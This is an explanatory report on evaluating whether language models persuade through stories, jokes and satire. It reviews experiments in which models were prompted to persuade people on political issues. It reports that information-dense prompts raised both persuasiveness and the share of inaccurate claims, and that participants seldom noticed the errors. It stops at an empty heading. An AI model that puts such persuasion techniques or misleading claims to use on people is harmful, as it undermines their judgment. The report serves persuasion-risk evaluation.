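# Testing Whether Language Models Persuade Through Stories, Jokes and Satire

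## How persuasion is measured, and why entertainment might change it

Persuasion research studies how messages change what people think. Psychologists have studied this for about a century, and in the last few years many researchers have started testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a typical test, the model gives reasons and evidence for a position, in a single message or a conversation, and the researchers check whether people come to agree with that position more. But people also pick up claims about politics and society from things they read for fun. *Entertainment framing* means presenting a persuasive claim inside a story, joke or satirical piece, and language models can write all three.

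*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, an object or an issue. Persuasion is any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. Some definitions are narrower. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) counts only influence that is intentional and not coercive. The broad definition is easier to use for measurement, because an experiment can show that a text changed people's attitudes without establishing whether anyone intended the change.

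### The basic experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a short text can raise support for the claim that cities should ban petrol leaf blowers. She recruits 600 people and asks each of them how far they agree, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). A computer then assigns them at random to three groups of 200. One group reads a plain argument for the ban, another reads a comic piece that makes the same claims, and a control group reads about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the question again. With invented numbers, the average scores might look like this:

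| Group | Before | After | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control text | 50 | 51 | |
| Plain argument | 50 | 56 | 56 − 51 = 5 |
| Comic piece | 50 | 54 | 54 − 51 = 3 |

The *persuasive effect* is the difference in average attitude between people who saw a message and a control group that did not. For the plain argument it is 5 points, because attitudes rose by 6 points among its readers and by 1 point in the control group, which read nothing about leaf blowers. The *format effect* is the persuasive effect of the entertaining version minus that of the plain one. Here it is 3 − 5 = −2 points, so the comic piece persuades, but less than the plain argument.

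Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and dislike of noise, so any later gap between them comes from the texts or from chance. Adjusting for answers to the "before" question makes the comparison much more precise, because what people thought ten minutes ago predicts much of what they think now. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design with nearly 77,000 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They measured agreement on a 0–100 scale before and after a conversation with a model, then compared the "after" scores of the treatment and control groups, adjusting for the "before" scores.

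A control group can change a persuasion study's conclusion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. People who read persuasive texts by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, moved by 0.055 on the study's scale, about as much as people who read neutral texts (0.056). Without the neutral texts for comparison, GPT-4 would have appeared to have a small persuasive effect.

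The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched a non-political video or, for one of the two issues, sometimes viewed a blank page. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), they chatted with a model in the same interface about a neutral topic such as recycling. The chat is the stricter comparison because it also cancels out any effect that simply talking to a chatbot has on people's answers.

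### Points and standard deviations

Researchers report persuasive effects in two main units. One is the *percentage point* (pp), a single point on the 0–100 agreement scale. The other is the *standardised effect*, written *d*, which divides the difference between groups by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. If attitudes to leaf blowers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the plain argument's effect is

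d = 5 / 25 = 0.20

and, going the other way, an effect of d = 0.30 is 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 points. On an issue that splits people towards the two ends of the scale the standard deviation might be 35, and the same 5 points would come to d = 0.14.

So a *d* means little unless one knows which standard deviation was used to calculate it. Dalmiere and colleagues also tested a model they had trained on persuasive arguments. It moved readers by 0.178, compared with 0.103 for the same model without that training, and they report the difference as d = 0.30. The divisor is about 0.25, which is the spread of people's *changes*, averaged over ten topics. People usually differ far more in what they think about an issue than in how far one text moves them, so dividing by the spread of attitudes would probably have given a smaller *d* from the same data.

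Other studies report odds, for instance the odds that a participant ends up agreeing more. Dalmiere and colleagues needed to turn such a result into a *d* when they planned their sample, and used a standard formula:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

An earlier experiment found that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, an odds ratio of 1.812, which converts to d = 0.33. This figure is approximate because the conversion formula assumes that the yes-or-no outcome reflects an underlying continuous range of opinion with a logistic distribution.

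The most common misreading concerns percentage points. A shift of 5 points is not 5% of people changing sides. Take 50 as the line between opposing the ban and supporting it:

- Everyone starts at either 20 or 80 and moves up by 5. Nobody crosses the line.
- One reader in ten jumps from 20 to 70 and the rest stay put. The average again rises by 5 points, but 10% of readers have changed sides.
- Attitudes follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and everyone moves up by 5. The share above the line goes from 50% to about 58%.

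The average alone does not distinguish these cases. Relative percentages cause a similar confusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one simply told to persuade. The effect rose from 8.34 to 10.60 points, a gain of a little over 2 points.

### Thinking and cues

Explanations of why a comic piece might persuade differently from an argument that makes the same claims usually start with the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s. "Elaboration" is their word for careful thought about information that bears on the issue. In persuasion, this means *scrutiny*, the effort a reader puts into checking whether a message's claims are true and its reasons good.

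Nobody can put that effort into every message. According to the model, scrutiny takes both motivation (the issue affects the reader, say) and ability (the reader knows something about the subject and isn't distracted). When both are high, persuasion depends largely on the quality of the arguments. When either is low, people rely on cues, such as an expert source, a pleasant feeling or the sheer number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion, though they treat them as two ends of a continuum. They also expect attitude changes that come from thought to last longer and resist counter-persuasion better than changes that come from cues.

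*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) is the classic test. At the University of Missouri, 145 students listened to a taped proposal that all final-year students must pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The researchers varied three things independently. The exam would start either next year, which made it personal, or in ten years. The proposal came either from a national commission under a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school. The arguments were either strong (mostly statistics and data) or weak (mostly quotations, opinions and examples).

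Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Averaged over the two sources, the strong arguments were more persuasive than the weak ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the expert source was only about 0.1 more persuasive than the schoolchildren. When the exam was ten years off, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3, and the expert's advantage grew to about 0.7.

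The groups were small, about 18 students in each combination, so the exact figures deserve little weight. One of the weak arguments was an anecdote about a friend of the author's who took such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Stories are made of personal anecdotes like this one, so a tester who compares a story with a statistical argument may be comparing weak reasons with strong ones, and mistake the result for an effect of format.

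An experiment by Chaiken (1980) comes closer to the contrast between a joke and a briefing paper. Less involved people changed their opinions more after one argument from a likable communicator than after five from an unlikable one. Highly involved people changed theirs slightly more after the five arguments. Petty and colleagues objected to this kind of design because the number of arguments can itself be a cue, since a reader can notice that a message gives many reasons without weighing any of them. The objection also applies to entertainment, because a joke has room for fewer reasons than an essay.

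Later experiments do not always find what the model predicts. In *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (2022), people primed to care about accuracy rated strongly argued features of a product 2.6 points above weakly argued ones, compared with 1.9 points for people primed to care about connection with others. The difference is in the predicted direction but modest. In *The danger of not being typical* (2025), an extra working-memory task, which ought to reduce people's ability to think, did not significantly change how much the strength of a message mattered. So a tester has to measure whether a distracting format has lowered scrutiny rather than assume it has.

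*Counterarguing*, which is narrower than scrutiny, means producing objections to a message while reading it or just after. The two often go together, but a reader may examine a good argument carefully and find nothing to object to, or object out of hostility without checking anything. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) contrasts counterarguing with bolstering, another way to resist, in which people think of support for what they already believe without addressing the message's reasons.

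### Stories, jokes and satire

Stories, jokes and satire make a claim in different ways. The four examples below all argue against leaf blowers, first plainly and then in each of the three forms.

- **Plain argument:** "Petrol leaf blowers wake whole streets, and a rake does the same job."
- **Story:** "Marta came off the night shift at seven and lay awake until ten while a man outside blew the same few leaves up and down the path; on Friday she bought him a rake." A story follows particular characters through connected events, and the claim rests on what happens to them.
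- **Joke:** "My neighbour's leaf blower is a marvel: it turns one man's leaves into forty people's problem." A joke sets up an expectation and then breaks it, for a laugh.
- **Satire:** "Council Praises Leaf Blowers for Waking Residents in Time to Hear the Other Leaf Blowers." Satire attacks a real target through irony, exaggeration or pretence. Its literal words may support the very thing it attacks, so the reader has to work out the claim.

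Stories, jokes and satire overlap, since a satirical short story can be full of jokes. The meaning of "narrative" also varies between studies. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, it means an AI system's explanation of its prediction in ordinary prose, with no characters or plot. Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to storytelling with a prompt that tells the model to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives, but the model does this within a political conversation, not in a piece that someone chose to read for pleasure.

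The elaboration likelihood model gives reasons to expect entertainment to lower scrutiny. A reader who is absorbed in a plot (narrative transportation) has less attention to spare for objections. Someone reading for fun may not notice an attempt to persuade them, and enjoyment can itself act as a cue. But readers may also dismiss a joke as only a joke (message discounting), and satire takes some thought to decode. Cues can also conflict. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (2019) found that people rated a speaker who used a narrative as warmer, but less competent, than one who used statistics.

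### Persuading more and being checked less

Researchers can test whether an entertaining message persuades more than a plain argument that makes the same claims, and whether readers check it less. Neither effect implies the other, as work on distraction shows. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, explain that distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive because it interrupts the favourable thoughts they would have prompted, and makes weak arguments more persuasive because it interrupts objections. Researchers therefore measure scrutiny by the difference in persuasion between strong and weak versions of a message, because only readers who think about the reasons will respond to their quality.

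Suppose the leaf-blower researcher runs her experiment again, with a strong and a weak version of each text. The persuasive effects, again invented, might be these:

| Format | Strong reasons | Weak reasons | Average effect | Strong–weak gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | +7 | −1 | +3 | 8 |
| Comic piece | +4 | +2 | +3 | 2 |

An author with a strong case would lose 3 points by making it funny, and an author with a weak case would gain 3. This shrinks the gap between strong and weak cases from 8 points to 2, which suggests that readers of the comic piece hardly told good reasons from bad ones. Because the two changes average to zero, a researcher who looked only at the average format effect would wrongly conclude that comedy makes no difference.

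## What current evaluations of model persuasion test

Most published tests of model persuasion use either a short written argument or a live text conversation, usually about politics. A few touch on storytelling, and the largest test described here used a storytelling prompt in about 10,000 conversations. None of these tests was designed to study jokes or satire, but they do measure how much models persuade people through open argument, which gives testers a baseline for entertaining versions.

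### The largest test and its storytelling prompt

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on British adults covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Participants discussed an issue by text with a model instructed to persuade them. They had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. They received no extra pay for continuing past the second turn, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

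For each conversation, the software picked one of eight prompts at random. Six prescribed a strategy, one let the model choose among those six strategies, and the basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The table shows how much more or less persuasive the model was with each prompt than with the basic one, and how many fact-checkable claims it made. The third experiment has its own columns because it used only leading commercial models of the time (two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3).

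| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect relative to the basic prompt, all experiments (pp) | Same, third experiment (pp) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetoric found in UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
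| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build compelling narratives | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's core moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Telling a model to use stories worked about as well as the basic prompt, which gave it no strategy. The estimated difference was −0.02 percentage points (pp) with a standard error of 0.23, so the true difference probably lies between about −0.5 and +0.4 pp. The basic prompt's effect was 8.34 pp, which implies roughly 8.3 pp for storytelling, compared with 10.60 pp for information.

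Storytelling did worse than the basic prompt in the first round of the first experiment (−0.64 pp) and in the third experiment (−0.80 pp), but better in the second round of the first experiment (+0.75 pp) and in the second experiment (+0.32 pp). None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but together they vary a little more than chance would usually produce (heterogeneity test, p ≈ 0.03). The models and issues changed between rounds, so storytelling may work better with some models or issues than others.

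### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the differences between prompts to *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers.

Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more (correlation 0.77), although with so few prompts the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 pp of persuasion. Training showed a similar pattern. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the reply the participant saw. With open-source models, this added 2.32 pp of persuasion and about one claim per conversation. Across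 all the conditions in the three experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

The number of claims only partly explains persuasion. In the third experiment, the norms, debate and mega prompts all produced about 12 claims per conversation, yet the mega prompt was 2.8 percentage points more persuasive than the norms prompt. What the claims are about and how the model uses them must also matter.

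When models made more claims, they also tended to make more false ones. With the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78% under the others. But the false claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and it was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, though the difference (−0.73 percentage points) was not statistically significant.

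### Why the storytelling result does not settle the matter

The storytelling prompt changed both the format and the number of claims. In the third experiment, storytelling conversations contained about 15 fewer claims than information conversations and were 3.6 percentage points less persuasive. If each claim adds 0.30 points, having 15 fewer would reduce persuasion by about 4.5 points, so by this estimate the story format itself added almost 1 point.

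Comparing storytelling with the basic prompt suggests that the format reduces persuasion instead. Storytelling conversations had 2.6 more claims than basic ones, which predicts a gain of about 0.8 pp, but they persuaded 0.8 pp less, a shortfall of 1.6 pp. The same data therefore suggest that storytelling helps or hurts depending on the prompt it is compared with, and the 0.30 pp per claim is only an average over prompts that differed in many other ways. An experiment has to hold the claims constant across formats to isolate the effect of format.

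A political conversation is also a poor substitute for a self-contained story. The participant has just rated their views on an issue, and their partner is plainly arguing about it. The participant replies every minute or so and the model has to respond to what they say, which leaves little room for the model to develop a plot or for the participant to become absorbed in one.

We also don't know how good the stories were. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for the presence of each strategy, and each prompt scored highest on its own strategy, so the models followed the storytelling instruction to some extent. But no human checked these grades, and they measure how much storytelling there was rather than whether anyone enjoyed it. Some of the models were also very small, and all are now old.

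The result does count against the idea that telling a model to use stories makes it more persuasive in political discussions. With about 10,000 storytelling conversations, an average advantage of even 1 percentage point over the basic prompt would very probably have shown up.

### Single messages

A story or satirical article is normally a single text, so tests of single messages are the closest existing precedent for testing entertainment. In two of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to a model. The message moved participants' views by 6.1 percentage points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved views by 2.9 and 3.6 points more. The researchers report these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1.

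The comparison looked different a month later, when the researchers asked participants in the first experiment for their views again:

| GPT-4o, first experiment | Straight after (pp) | One month later (pp) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first round | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation, second round | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| 200-word message | 6.1 | 3.0 | about 50% |

A month later, conversation's advantage over the single message had almost disappeared. The estimate for the message is imprecise (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points), but the drop in the advantage is statistically significant. An evaluation that measures attitudes only once, immediately afterwards, could therefore rank two formats differently from one that measures them again a month later.

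Studies disagree on whether conversation persuades more, even straight afterwards. Argyle and co-authors (2025) prompted GPT-4 to use several approaches to persuading Americans about immigration and school education, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the results of this smaller study contrast sharply with their own. The smaller study's method is useful for testing entertainment, because a model can produce many variations of an argument while keeping the tone, style and format consistent. A researcher who compares one human-written story with one human-written essay cannot easily tell whether the format or some accident of the writing made the difference.

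The best-known test of static messages is *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai and colleagues, 2025). It used GPT-3 with 600 participants and GPT-3.5 with 1,008, kept messages under 200 words, and measured support for a policy on a 101-point scale. According to a summary in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), the models' messages could change attitudes on subjects such as smoking and gun control as much as messages by people. The design would need little change to test a story or a comic piece instead of an essay.

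### Models against people

Many evaluations test whether a model beats a *human baseline*, the persuasive effect that people achieve on the same task under stated conditions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 such comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), where Hedges' g is a standardised effect like *d* with a small correction for sample size. Models and people were about equally persuasive on average, but the results varied a lot between studies.

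One of the seven studies, on stories, contributed two comparisons of GPT-4 with human writers on health topics, with 734 participants between them, about 4% of the total. Hölbling and colleagues count it among the studies in which models did not outperform people. Because it compared stories by a model with stories by people, it shows who wrote the more persuasive story, but not whether a story persuades more than a plain argument. Testers can easily confuse these two questions, because the result of either could be called "the persuasiveness of AI stories".

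Hölbling and colleagues also observe that the human messages in these studies were usually more vivid and emotionally engaging, while the models' messages relied more on analysis and information. If that is still true, a test based on factual arguments favours the models, but a test based on stories might not.

The meta-analysis covers only work that appeared by May 2025, and its models range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of its comparisons comes from Liu and colleagues, who had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders steer quiz-takers towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz-takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9% of the time. The gap was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). Claude's influence faded over repeated questions, while the humans' influence did not.

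More recent models are much more persuasive than expert humans, at least in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched people in real time with either a human persuader or one of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The models used the information prompt that had worked best in 2025. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

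| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (pp) | The models' lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. The last row compares them only with the models in that second experiment. Measured the same way, the models' lead before coaching was 6.0 pp. Coaching narrowed the gap, although the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

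The human baseline ranges from 4.7 to 9.7 pp on the same ten issues, depending on who the people are and how they prepare. A model that moved readers by 7 pp would be clearly more persuasive than random members of the public but less persuasive than the debaters. The baseline for stories and jokes will also depend on who writes them, since the gap between an average survey participant and a professional comedian is presumably at least as wide.

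Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

### Where the models' lead comes from

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. So the researchers ran a version that limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

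Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely (R² = 0.89), so the link between information and persuasion reported in 2025 also appears with newer models and with people. However, the limit on length and speed changed several things at once. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. The experiment shows that the models' advantage depends on their extra output, but it does not prove that the claims in that output account for the whole advantage.

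This may help explain why the older studies found a tie. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used single messages, in which a model has no advantage in speed and often none in length. A short story or a joke limits a model in the same way, so a model that beats debaters in a long, fact-filled exchange may not beat a good writer at 300 words of fiction.

In the 2026 study, persuaders in 71% of the human conversations said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who preferred facts may have differed in skill. The comparison also groups stories with two quite different techniques.

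### What the tests reveal about scrutiny

Nearly all of these evaluations measure whether people change their minds. They provide much less evidence about whether people check what they read. None reports a comparison of strong and weak arguments, which would measure this directly.

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest. It compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, close to zero. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants may have thought hard about the arguments but missed the errors because they lacked the knowledge to spot them and could hardly look up 37 claims in 15 minutes.

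The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to evaluate claims and think of objections. If so, a dense factual argument can lower scrutiny too, which matters when choosing a plain argument to compare with entertainment. If the plain version is packed with statistics, readers may check it no more carefully than they would a story, and the tester could wrongly conclude that stories don't reduce scrutiny.

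### Actions and lasting effects

In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

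Changing attitudes and changing behaviour can take different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports petition experiments in which effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated across conditions. The most effective prompt for getting signatures let the model combine several strategies. The poor result for storytelling in 2025 was for attitudes only, so it is weak evidence about whether a story could get someone to sign a petition or donate.

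Most of the effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their views again. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, too little to distinguish from zero. When the researchers tested the charity conversations again with a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either Claude or the canvassers.

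### Comparisons between models, and the developers' own tests

Persuasiveness also differs between companies' models. Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. They also report that results for information-based prompts contrast with the earlier findings. A fact-heavy argument may not be the strongest plain version for every model, so a tester should try more than one plain version before concluding that a story persuades better.

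Developers have also run their own persuasion tests. Anthropic published one in 2024, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last. The outside studies do not show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now test before a release, or whether any of those tests include stories, humour or satire. Anyone relying on a developer's statement that a model poses little persuasion risk should check what participants read, what the control group did, and whether the score measures changed attitudes or only how convincing people found the text. If every test used open argument, the statement does not cover persuasion through stories, humour or satire.

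## What experiments show about stories and scrutiny

Psychologists have studied persuasion through stories since the early 1990s, nearly always using stories written by people. Their experiments provide strong evidence that a story can change what people believe about the real world. It is less clear whether stories persuade better than plain arguments, and less clear still whether they do so by lowering scrutiny.

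### From absorption to belief

Most of this research builds on *narrative transportation*, a state in which a story absorbs the reader's attention, feelings and mental imagery. In 1993, the psychologist Richard Gerrig developed the comparison between reading and travel, in which a reader goes some distance from the real world, loses touch with parts of it, and comes back somewhat changed. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) turned this comparison into a theory of persuasion and a questionnaire to test it.

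A story first has to draw the reader in, which depends partly on the writing. Green and Brock had students at Ohio State University rate their absorption in several stories on a scale from 15 to 105. An excerpt from a bestseller and an anthologised classic scored a little over 70, while a story from a mystery magazine and one from earlier psychology experiments scored about 60. Absorption also depends on the plot. It fell from 73.9 to 62.3 when the researchers rewrote a story about a girl's murder in a shopping centre so that she instead got the giggles from a clown blowing bubbles. Green (2004), in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, also found that people became more absorbed when they already knew something about a story's themes, for instance because they had gay friends or relatives.

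A reader absorbed in a story focuses on it and finds it harder to recall facts that contradict it. Someone thinking carefully about an argument instead draws on their own knowledge and opinions to judge it. Green and Brock also rely on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes extra effort. An absorbed reader has less attention for that effort and less desire to interrupt the story. A story is also harder to argue with because it often implies its claims without stating them, and because people come to it for enjoyment.

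Transportation might change beliefs by reducing counterarguing, but it could also change them without any drop in scrutiny. The events may feel like something the reader has lived through, and direct experience strongly influences attitudes. Or the reader may grow fond of a character and give more weight to what that character believes or suffers.

Later research suggests that absorbed readers are less cut off from the world than previously thought. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe absorption as rising and falling during a story, with attention most focused at moments of suspense. They also cite work by Tchernev and colleagues in which more absorbed people thought more about themselves and the real world. If that is right, absorbed readers could still use their own knowledge to object.

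### Green and Brock's experiments

Three of the four experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story that Green and Brock adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The events imply that such places are dangerous and that psychiatric patients need supervision, though the story contains no argument for either claim. Students read it, answered questions about these beliefs, and rated how absorbed they had been. The researchers then split them at the median into more and less absorbed readers.

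The table shows how much closer the more absorbed readers were to the story's implied beliefs than the less absorbed readers were. Each figure is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Experiment | Participants | Violence is common | Psychiatric patients need supervision | The world is unjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 69 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
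| 3 | 274 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

All nine gaps point the same way. Several are too small on their own to distinguish from chance, but the difference for each belief is statistically significant when the three experiments are combined. However, the students in effect sorted themselves into the two groups, so these are only correlations. Green and Brock tried to control absorption by telling some students to immerse themselves in the story like an actor preparing a role, and others to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old. The instructions barely changed how absorbed people were. Some of the students looking for hard words said they had tried to do the task but got caught up in the story.

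For the second experiment, Green and Brock invented a more direct measure of scrutiny. After answering all the other questions, students went back through the story and circled "false notes", places where it contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. Less absorbed readers drew 10.5 circles on average, compared with 4.1 for more absorbed readers.

This is the best-known evidence that absorbed readers are less critical, but it comes from one experiment with fewer than 70 people, who each drew between 0 and 48 circles. The task also measures what people can find when asked to look for errors, which may differ from what they noticed the first time. People who enjoy thinking hard drew no more circles than others. Green and Brock take this as a sign that absorption differs from ordinary careful thought, but it might also mean that the circles are a poor measure of scrutiny. The sample was too small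 to test whether finding fewer false notes caused readers to change their beliefs more.

The fourth experiment provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect. It used a shorter, less gripping story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, who refuse to kill each other for food. This time the word-hunting task did reduce absorption, from 63.8 to 59.0. Green and Brock then measured agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty to friends, on a scale from 1 to 7:

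| Group | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| No story, or an unrelated one | 4.50 |
| Read the story while looking for difficult words | 4.65 |
| Read the story normally | 4.86 |

The story had a persuasive effect of 0.36 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, when people read it normally. The effect was less than half as large when they were looking for difficult words. Green and Brock assigned the instructions at random, so readers' earlier opinions cannot easily explain the difference.

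But the task may have done more than reduce absorption. Readers who searched for words also remembered the story slightly less well, and after adjustment for memory the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). Green and Brock reply that memory did not predict beliefs. Either way, the result shows that a story persuades less when people pay attention to something else, but not that absorption keeps attentive readers from raising objections.

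### Does it matter that a story is invented?

Green and Brock also told some readers that the story was fiction and others that it was a true account. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. The label had no consistent effect on readers' absorption or beliefs.

In the first three experiments, about a third of readers could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true, so they may not have taken in the label. In the fourth, students had to identify the label before reading and then saw the correct answer. Only 11 of 165 got the label wrong after reading, and fiction still persuaded about as well as fact. With around 80 readers per label, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

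Readers who know that a story is invented don't seem to dismiss its lessons completely. This is evidence against the idea that people automatically discount a message when it comes as entertainment, at least for realistic stories. It also means that testers can't rely on labeling a story "fiction" to make readers more careful.

### Rival explanations

In 2002 Michael Slater and Donna Rouner adapted Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model to entertainment. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasoning behind this *extended elaboration likelihood model*. People argue back when they are aware of an argument and focused on judging it, and a compelling story makes them less aware of it. In the original model, people scrutinise an argument more when they have a personal stake in it. The extended model replaces personal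 stakes with interest in the plot and characters, which reduces scrutiny because people who want to know what happens next have a reason not to stop and object.

Emily Moyer-Gusé's broader account of resistance, from 2008, includes both counterarguing and *reactance*, the urge to push back when one feels pressured to change, however good the reasons are. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, explain how involvement might reduce both. A reader caught up in the plot may not notice the attempt to persuade them. A reader who feels close to a character may trust that character and accept a message that conflicts with their own views.

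Identification goes further than liking or trusting a character. People who identify with a character lose awareness of themselves for a while and take on the character's perspective and goals. Green and Appel report that identification and transportation often occur together but are distinct, and that several studies have found identification to be one of the ways stories change attitudes. Another possibility, from Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, is that audiences copy characters who do well.

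A successful story usually fits all of these explanations, but they suggest different experiments. If stories persuade because readers don't notice the persuasion, warning readers that the story about Marta and the leaf blower comes from a campaign group should weaken its effect. If stories persuade because readers identify with a character, telling the same events from the point of view of the man with the leaf blower should weaken or even reverse the effect, even though readers would be just as absorbed.

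Existing evidence does not clearly favour one account. Green and Brock found that more absorbed readers liked the characters more, but this liking helped explain only one of the four beliefs examined. Rahmani and colleagues compared dramas designed to change minds with films and programmes made mainly to entertain. The average effects were almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.24 standard deviations respectively. If hiding the persuasive purpose were crucial, one might expect the entertainment to have a larger effect. But the two groups of studies differed in topic and setting, and makers of educational dramas also try not to sound like teachers.

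### Stories against nothing, and stories against arguments

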